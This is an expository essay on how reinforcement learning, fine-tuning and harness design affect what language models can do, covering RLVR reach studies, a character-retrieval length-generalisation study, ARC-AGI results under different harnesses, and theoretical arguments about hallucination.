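Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and only five remained after more sampling and a reading of the answers. In 87 of the first 121 cases, the base model solved the problem when given 56 more tries. ProRL v2's gain on physics came mainly from finishing in time. Across all the models, longer training was associated with hardly any more reach.

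Much of the gain from finishing within the length limit came from an ability the base models already had but the limit had hidden. On problems where the trained models did better within 4,000 tokens, their success rate was 68%, compared with 44% for the base models. When the base models could write 64,000 tokens, their success rate on these problems rose to 80%.

These results come from a single author. All the base models had already learned to write long chains of thought, so there may have been less left to gain. The main set of physics problems also excludes those that one particular base model never solved, which limits how much reach can appear. On a harder set without this filter, reach was still at most 1.8 points.

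*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports on 29 school-level problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, the base model solved them 23.5% of the time on average, and it solved every one within 64 tries. The paper also reports that sustained training modestly improved reasoning, though much more of the gain came from better formatting of answers.

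The best recent evidence for new abilities comes from problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 tries. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some of these became solvable during training, both among problems like those in the training set and on a separate benchmark. Part of this change is due to chance, since a model that succeeds on average once in 500 tries will fail 256 times in a row 60% of the time. But when training used only problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries) rose above the base model's over the whole benchmark. Training on easier problems could lower it. The model may therefore have gained abilities even if pass@256 falls after ordinary training, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others.

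Studies of internal states also reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes the probabilities of outputs but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one at the end, and interprets them as newly built. The two findings are compatible because they concern different features. The 13 features may also not be entirely new, since a feature that is inactive on the test problems might be active on others.

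Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues treat one correct answer in hundreds of tries as a sign that the base model can solve a problem. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success under some conditions, so a 1% success rate does not meet it unless another prompt raises the rate. Reinforcement learning can therefore create a capability in their sense even if the base model had occasionally solved all the problems. For the models that Yang tested, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning made success more frequent rather than producing new solutions, but the experiment on unsolved problems shows that this is not a fixed limit of the method.

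### When does fine-tuning uncover an ability, and when does it teach one?

By itself, success after fine-tuning shows only that the design has suitable weights. But some changes to the weights are too simple to contain the ability. In the exclusive-or network with s stuck at 1, raising the weight on s from −1 to −0.4 makes the network correct on all four inputs. One training example, (0,1) with the answer 1, is enough to show that the weight should rise, yet it contains no information about the answer for (1,1). The rest of exclusive-or must already have been in the other weights.

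Harding and Sharadin suggest a similar test for large models. If fine-tuning succeeds with very little computation compared with the original training, that is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that the training method alone does not show whether an ability is new. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations can teach new behaviour, and reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify what it already does.

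The number of examples a network needs is by itself a poor measure of whether an ability was already in its weights, because one example can teach a new fact. Gupta and colleagues' meta-trained network needed only a few labelled pictures of a new type of shape because its earlier training had prepared it to learn from few examples. Starting from CLIP's weights helped Tartaglini and colleagues' networks learn sameness, but we cannot tell from this whether those weights already contained a way to judge sameness or only made one easier to learn.

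A more informative test uses answers that the examples could not have supplied. With Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a model can be fine-tuned to answer questions about some people and then tested on others. If it answers correctly, the fine-tuning taught it how to answer, but the facts about the others must have come from its earlier training. The test is less clear for a skill such as addition, because a few examples may be enough to teach a rule that covers every new case.

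Another approach is to measure how much information the adaptation contains. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of performance. It examines how much shorter that program can be when it can use a given model. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt pretrained models to perform well at mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions.

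Whether a few kilobytes is small depends on the task. Storing the birth dates of 10,000 people takes almost 19 kilobytes if each date could be any of about 30,000 days. If a one-kilobyte change lets a model give them all correctly, the dates must already have been in its weights. But a program for long multiplication fits easily into one kilobyte, so a change of that size could contain the whole method. The size of the change should therefore be compared with the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops another measure based on description length, also intended to distinguish teaching a model an ability from uncovering one it already has.

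None of this work establishes how many examples it takes for training to teach an ability rather than uncover it. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, after pretraining alone a model often needs a program of megabytes or even gigabytes to perform well, and further training reduces this to less than a kilobyte. Whether the later training created the ability or uncovered it therefore depends on the program size allowed, since the pretrained model lacks the ability under a limit of one kilobyte but has it under a limit of one gigabyte.

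## What can be inferred from large language models in use

A language model with 70 billion weights is too large to build by hand or analyse completely, and outsiders often don't know the design of a commercial model. Researchers can still derive predictions from a theory of the design, compare them with the trained model's behaviour, and train the model further to see which failures disappear. The clearest example so far uses a very simple task, finding a character in a string.

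### Fetching the character to the left or to the right

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, gave language models strings of letters and digits. Each string was followed by a query, a character that occurs in the string, and the model had to output the query's neighbour. In the string ns0w6up9v8 with the query u, the right neighbour is p and the left neighbour is 6.

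If the query occurs several times, the task has to specify which occurrence to use. In c8r5r5r3r6r0 with the query r, the first r has 8 on its left and 5 on its right, while the last r has 6 on its left and 0 on its right. In four other tasks, the model copies a whole string, forwards or backwards, with or without repeated characters.

Transformers can in principle express all of these tasks, so the TC⁰ bound on a single pass does not rule any of them out. Veitsman and colleagues used C-RASP, a restricted relative of the programming language RASP, to predict which tasks a transformer will learn in a form that also works on longer strings. A C-RASP program computes values at every position in a text. It can check which symbol is at a position, count the earlier positions where some condition holds, and add, subtract or compare such counts. The version used here can also use limited information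 about positions, such as whether a position is odd or even and which symbol is one place back, but it cannot compare two distant positions directly.

Finding the right neighbour of a query that occurs once takes three steps:

1. At each position, record the symbol one place back.
2. For each pair of symbols, such as u and p, check whether the pair occurs anywhere in the text so far.
3. Output the symbol that forms a pair with the query and comes after it.

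To find the left neighbour, the program outputs the symbol that comes before the query in a pair. The other steps stay the same, so C-RASP gives no reason to expect one direction to be harder.

For the first of several occurrences, the program also checks at each position whether the symbol has occurred before, and ignores repeats. It cannot identify the last r in the same way, because no position has access to later ones. Veitsman and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can overcome this limit, and that it applies equally to left and right neighbours.

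Copying shows a similar division between strings with and without repeated characters. If no character repeats, a program can copy the string by repeatedly finding the character to the right of the one it just wrote. If characters repeat, the one just written no longer identifies the place in the string, and an earlier proof shows that no C-RASP program can copy such strings at all lengths.

Earlier researchers proved that if a program exists for a task, an idealised form of training produces a transformer that generalises to longer inputs. The evidence that transformers fail to generalise when no program exists comes from experiments rather than from a proof. The proof assumes that the network has either a separate vector for each position or no position information, whereas Llama and Qwen models use rotary encodings, which represent relative distances.

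Veitsman and colleagues therefore trained small transformers with both kinds of encoding from random weights, on strings of up to 50 characters, and tested them on strings of up to 150. The results matched the predictions, except that networks with rotary encodings did not generalise perfectly when trained directly to copy strings without repeats. Networks trained to fetch a single neighbour did generalise perfectly, and applying one of them repeatedly copied the whole string. Suitable weights therefore existed, but direct training on copying did not produce them.

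### What eight models did when prompted

Veitsman and colleagues tested four large base models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion) and the instruction-tuned version of each. They used 1,500 strings at each of five lengths from 10 to 50 and repeated the tests with three random seeds. Spaces between the characters made each one a separate token. The prompts contained up to five solved examples, and the retrieval tests used twenty different templates.

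The right neighbour was easier to retrieve than the left one in every model, at every length and with every template. Copying forwards was also easier than copying backwards. Some templates contained only examples, without the words "left" or "right", so the wording of the instruction does not explain the gap. Larger and instruction-tuned models were better at retrieving the left neighbour but still had a clear gap.

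Two other results did not match the theory's division of the tasks. The models copied strings with repeated characters almost perfectly in the forward direction, although no C-RASP program exists for this, and they were poor at finding the neighbours of a first occurrence, for which a program exists. Neither result contradicts the theory, which concerns generalisation to inputs longer than those in training. Strings of 50 characters are short compared with the texts in pretraining, and the theory doesn't guarantee that pretraining will teach any particular task.

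### What changed after fine-tuning

To find out which failures came from pretraining, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model with about 1.5 billion weights, on each task separately. They trained it on strings of up to 100 characters and tested it on strings of 101 to 200 (for copying, these lengths include the copy). GPT-2 XL has a separate vector for each position, so they shifted the position numbers at random during training. Otherwise the model could have failed on longer strings simply because training had not covered the later vectors.

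| Task | C-RASP program exists | Prompted Llama and Qwen models, up to 50 characters | Fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, 101 to 200 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of a query that occurs once | Yes | Good on the right, worse on the left | Perfect |
| Neighbour of the first occurrence | Yes | Poor, and worse on the left | Perfect |
| Neighbour of the last occurrence | No | Poor, and worse on the left | Not perfect |
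| Copying without repeated characters | Yes | Good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
| Copying with repeated characters | No | Almost perfect forwards, worse backwards | Not perfect |

The gap between left and right largely disappeared, as the theory predicted. For the tasks without a program, the training loss still fell to zero, but accuracy dropped on the longer strings.

The models did badly on the neighbours of both first and last occurrences, so their answers to prompts alone might have suggested that both failures had the same cause. The theory predicted that only the task about first occurrences would generalise after targeted training, and fine-tuning confirmed this. The poor retrieval of first occurrences and the gap between left and right are therefore best explained by what the models learned in pretraining.

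This inference is weaker for the Llama and Qwen models themselves, because Veitsman and colleagues did not fine-tune them. They also report only runs whose training loss reached zero, so it is unknown how often training finds good weights.

### Latent or newly taught?

Veitsman and colleagues describe the ability to do the left-hand task as latent and hard to elicit without fine-tuning, but they also write that fine-tuning works only by teaching the model what it lacks. For a query that occurs once, they fine-tuned the model with 30 passes through 45,000 examples, which is enough to teach a simple rule from scratch.

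Evidence from inside the models suggests that they already had part of the ability. An attention head in an early layer records at each position which token came before it. To retrieve the token to the right of the query, a later head, called an induction head, finds the position whose recorded predecessor is the query and copies the token there. To retrieve the token to the left, an "anti-induction head" finds the query's earlier occurrence and copies the predecessor recorded there.

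Veitsman and colleagues disabled each kind of head while the models copied strings. In the pretrained models, disabling the anti-induction heads harmed backward copying but not forward copying, so the models used these heads before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on backward copying then strengthened them. After fine-tuning, disabling the relevant heads reduced accuracy to zero, and disabling the other kind had no effect.

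The strengths probably differ because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token. When a phrase repeats, the token that followed it last time is a good guess for what comes next, while the token before it is already in the context and doesn't need to be predicted. Veitsman and colleagues propose a similar explanation but did not examine the pretraining data.

### Why the remaining failures are hard to classify

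Veitsman and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining doesn't overcome the transformer's fundamental limits on length generalisation, but the failures on last occurrences and repeated characters are not necessarily strict limits of the design. For any fixed length, a transformer can copy a string with repeats by storing which input position belongs to which output position. A construction that covers longer strings needs a larger network or larger weights, so the theory makes it unlikely that training on short strings will lead to weights that also work on long ones.

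Some setting of GPT-2 XL's weights may well copy 200 characters without error. Fine-tuning the model on strings of that length would be a simple test. If it then copied new strings of the same length without error, the original failure would be one of learnability from shorter examples, caused by the design and the training data together. Veitsman and colleagues raise the related question of whether generalising to longer texts matters much in practice for larger models, since their pretraining texts are already so long.

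They also looked for the limit in more natural text by asking the models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of shuffled Lorem Ipsum, a Latin-like filler text with many repeated words. Copying errors almost always started after an ambiguous token, meaning one followed by different tokens in different parts of the paragraph. For example, "magnam" came before a full stop in one place and before "velit" in another, and a model wrote "velit" where the sentence should have ended.

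This fits the theory, although chance explains some of it. About 45% of the distinct tokens in a paragraph were ambiguous, and they probably made up a larger share of all positions, because a token has to occur at least twice to be ambiguous. In a control test, two of the smaller models copied 500 passages from recent research papers without a mistake. Those passages were just as long and also contained repeated words, so the limit matters mainly when the meaning of a text gives no clue to what comes next, as with random identifiers or DNA sequences.

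### Rising benchmark scores

Most claims about the limits of large models rest on benchmarks, for which no comparable theory exists. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a well-known benchmark, a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the first version stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. A preview of OpenAI's o3 then did very well, and the publicly released o3 scored 53% at a medium setting, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark's second version.

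On that second version, o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in a 2025 competition reached 24%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored 92.5% in July 2026. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation behind the benchmark, lists 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

The 3.0% was not a permanent limit of AI models, but it is hard to say which limit the later models overcame. Between o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI may have changed the architecture, size, training data and reinforcement learning, and it has not published enough detail for outsiders to separate the effects of these changes. The later models may also write longer chains of thought and so take more computing steps. If o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol were transformers of the same size, the earlier failure would have been a limit of training or of the step budget,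 but nobody outside the company can check whether they were.

The amount of computation already complicated the results for o3. The preview's high score on the first version of the benchmark used a very large amount of computation, and the weaker public models were different releases. Chollet and colleagues describe the main development of 2025 as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to one task. A score produced this way reflects both the model and the search around it.

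A high score may also come from weaknesses in the test. According to the survey, most tasks in the first version needed only one or two reasoning steps, the types of rule had statistical regularities, and brute-force search could find many solutions given enough computing time. The second version was designed to remove such shortcuts. A low score followed by a high one is therefore good evidence against the claim that no such system could pass this test, but weak evidence about why earlier systems failed it.

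### The same model with different software around it

Testers ran the same model in two ways on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the benchmark, which allows a more informative comparison. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions. The model has to find out how each game works by playing it, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. A program called a harness sends the model each new screen, passes its actions to the game and determines what earlier material the model can still read.

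ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results in two harnesses on the same day in September 2026. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses long conversations so that the model doesn't have to manage them through its notes.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
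|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores differ by 37 percentage points, although the weights and architecture were the same. That part of the apparent limit came from what the software allowed the model to read. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

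OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI was testing its own model. It introduced the two settings one after the other but published scores only for both together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

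These findings also affect earlier explanations of failure. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models, which scored below 1%, often noticed the effect of an action without turning it into a general rule, and sometimes completed a level without learning the game. Both patterns would be unsurprising in a system that lost its reasoning after each move, but they could also be weaknesses of the models. Only a run of the same models with their reasoning preserved could settle the matter.

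The higher score is the better measure of what the weights support, because the settings behind it preserve what the model itself has written and add no information about the games. A better harness may do part of the task for the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the benchmark, responded to this concern by rejecting harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, while accepting general settings that are open to every user. The lower score is still useful for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions.

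Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is misleading because the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That improvement must come from changes to the model, but the scores don't show whether OpenAI changed the design, the training or both.

### Are confident false answers unavoidable?

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, usually called hallucinations. Some researchers argue that no model can avoid them, and others blame the way developers train and score models.

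Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. In their main proof, they list all possible models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define a "true" answer f(s_i) that differs from model h_i's output for s_i, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one input. The proof doesn't depend on the architecture or the training.

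They extend this to infinitely many errors per model, but the printed proof contains a mistake. It assigns model number k mod (k + 1) to input k, and this number is always k, so each model comes up only once. The result still holds if the list returns to every model infinitely often, for example in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, and so on.

A larger problem is that the proof defines the truth so that the models get it wrong. It shows that no model would be right under every possible definition of the truth, not that every model is wrong about chemistry or history. Another of their theorems avoids this by using a real problem, whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for all programs. If a model made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could correct them with a table, and the corrected model would be the algorithm Turing ruled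 out. So any model that answers yes or no to every case makes infinitely many mistakes.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a different conclusion because they count "I don't know" as a valid answer. A system would never state a falsehood if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know". The same approach works for Turing's problem. A system can run the given program for a thousand steps, then answer "it stops" if the program has stopped and "I don't know" if it hasn't.

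The theorems of Mohsin and colleagues don't rule out such a system, because they count any output other than the true answer as a hallucination. The two papers are therefore compatible on this point. No model can answer every question correctly, but a model can avoid false answers by leaving some questions unanswered. Mohsin and colleagues make a similar point when they write that a model facing an undecidable question must either refuse, and so be incomplete, or risk an error.

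### How training and scoring produce guesses

Kalai and colleagues do prove that some errors are unavoidable for base models, the models that pretraining produces. They compare generating statements with the easier task of classifying them as true or false. Let err be the share of the model's outputs that are false, and let err_iiv be the error rate if one uses the model's own probabilities to classify statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods. Then

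err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements and δ measures miscalibration. This is the difference between how often the model outputs the statements it rates as likely and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if there were a difference, raising or lowering all those probabilities together would reduce the loss.

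Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. If the model's probabilities separate true from false birthdays no better than a coin toss, err_iiv is one half and the bound is close to 1. The share of birthday facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how often new questions will concern people the data never covered. If that share is 20%, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts.

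This limit comes from the data and the objective. Some setting of the weights would encode the right birthdays, but nothing in the training text identifies that setting. The bound also fits the observation, summarised in *PhantomBench* (2026), that models invent information most often about concepts that are rare in their training data.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this right-or-wrong scoring. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points, so a model that is 50% sure would lose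 four points on average by answering.

The argument about incentives is convincing, and Mohsin and colleagues also accept that benchmarks reward guessing. But Kalai and colleagues don't report an experiment in which changing the scores made models hallucinate less, so the size of the effect is unknown. A model could also avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to every question, but it would be useless. Other theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues cite finds a trade-off between avoiding invalid outputs and producing the full range of valid ones.

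### When an error does come from the design

Kalai and colleagues distinguish models that are poor because of their design from models that are poor as trained instances. Their example of a design limit is the trigram model, a type of language model common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". In both cases it predicts the next word only from "out of", so it must give "her" the same probability each time. A higher probability for "her" leaves less for "his", so the model's average error rate across the two sentences is at least one half with any weights.

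When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. Its tokenizer splits the word into pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, listed the letters one by one and answered correctly. DeepSeek trained both models from the same base model, so the layers and tokenizer alone don't explain the failure. R1 was trained differently and also took more steps, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

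### The claim that language models are the wrong design

The broadest claims about design concern human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, maintains that large language models are not a viable path to it, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. If his claim is about the design, it means that no amount of data or training will be enough and that researchers need a different kind of system.

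In 2023, LeCun popularised the argument that small error rates compound because language models write one token after another. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Small error rates did compound when models tracked 1,000 room swaps. But e depends on the weights, and a model that reads its own text can correct a mistake instead of building on it. The argument would establish a limit of the design only if no weights could make e small enough or make such corrections reliable.

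"Human-level intelligence" is also too vague for a proof. A testable claim would name a task that people can do, a standard of success, and a design with a fixed size and a limit on steps, and would specify whether the model may use tools or keep notes. The best evidence for LeCun's claim would then resemble the study by Veitsman and colleagues, in that a theory would predict the failure in advance and the failure would persist when researchers varied the training widely. The evidence would be stronger if another design succeeded with the same data and computing power.

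LeCun's word "path" can also be read as the weaker claim that suitable weights might exist but no feasible training could find them. They might exist because transformers can simulate any computer program if they have unlimited steps and precision. This claim about learnability would have to cover training methods that nobody has tried yet.

Defenders of language models can cite Astra, which, according to ARC Prize, turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with notes on the objects, rules and planned moves. In the Provider Adapter harness, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. The result contradicts any claim that systems of this type can't build a working model of a new environment from experience.

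Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 don't refute LeCun's broader claim. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize does not regard Astra as having human-level general intelligence. OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture, so LeCun could reply that Astra is no longer the kind of system he meant. If he objects only to systems trained purely to predict text, his claim is about training, and the same transformer could still succeed if trained differently. If he objects to the transformer itself, the results count against his claim only to the extent that Astra is a transformer.
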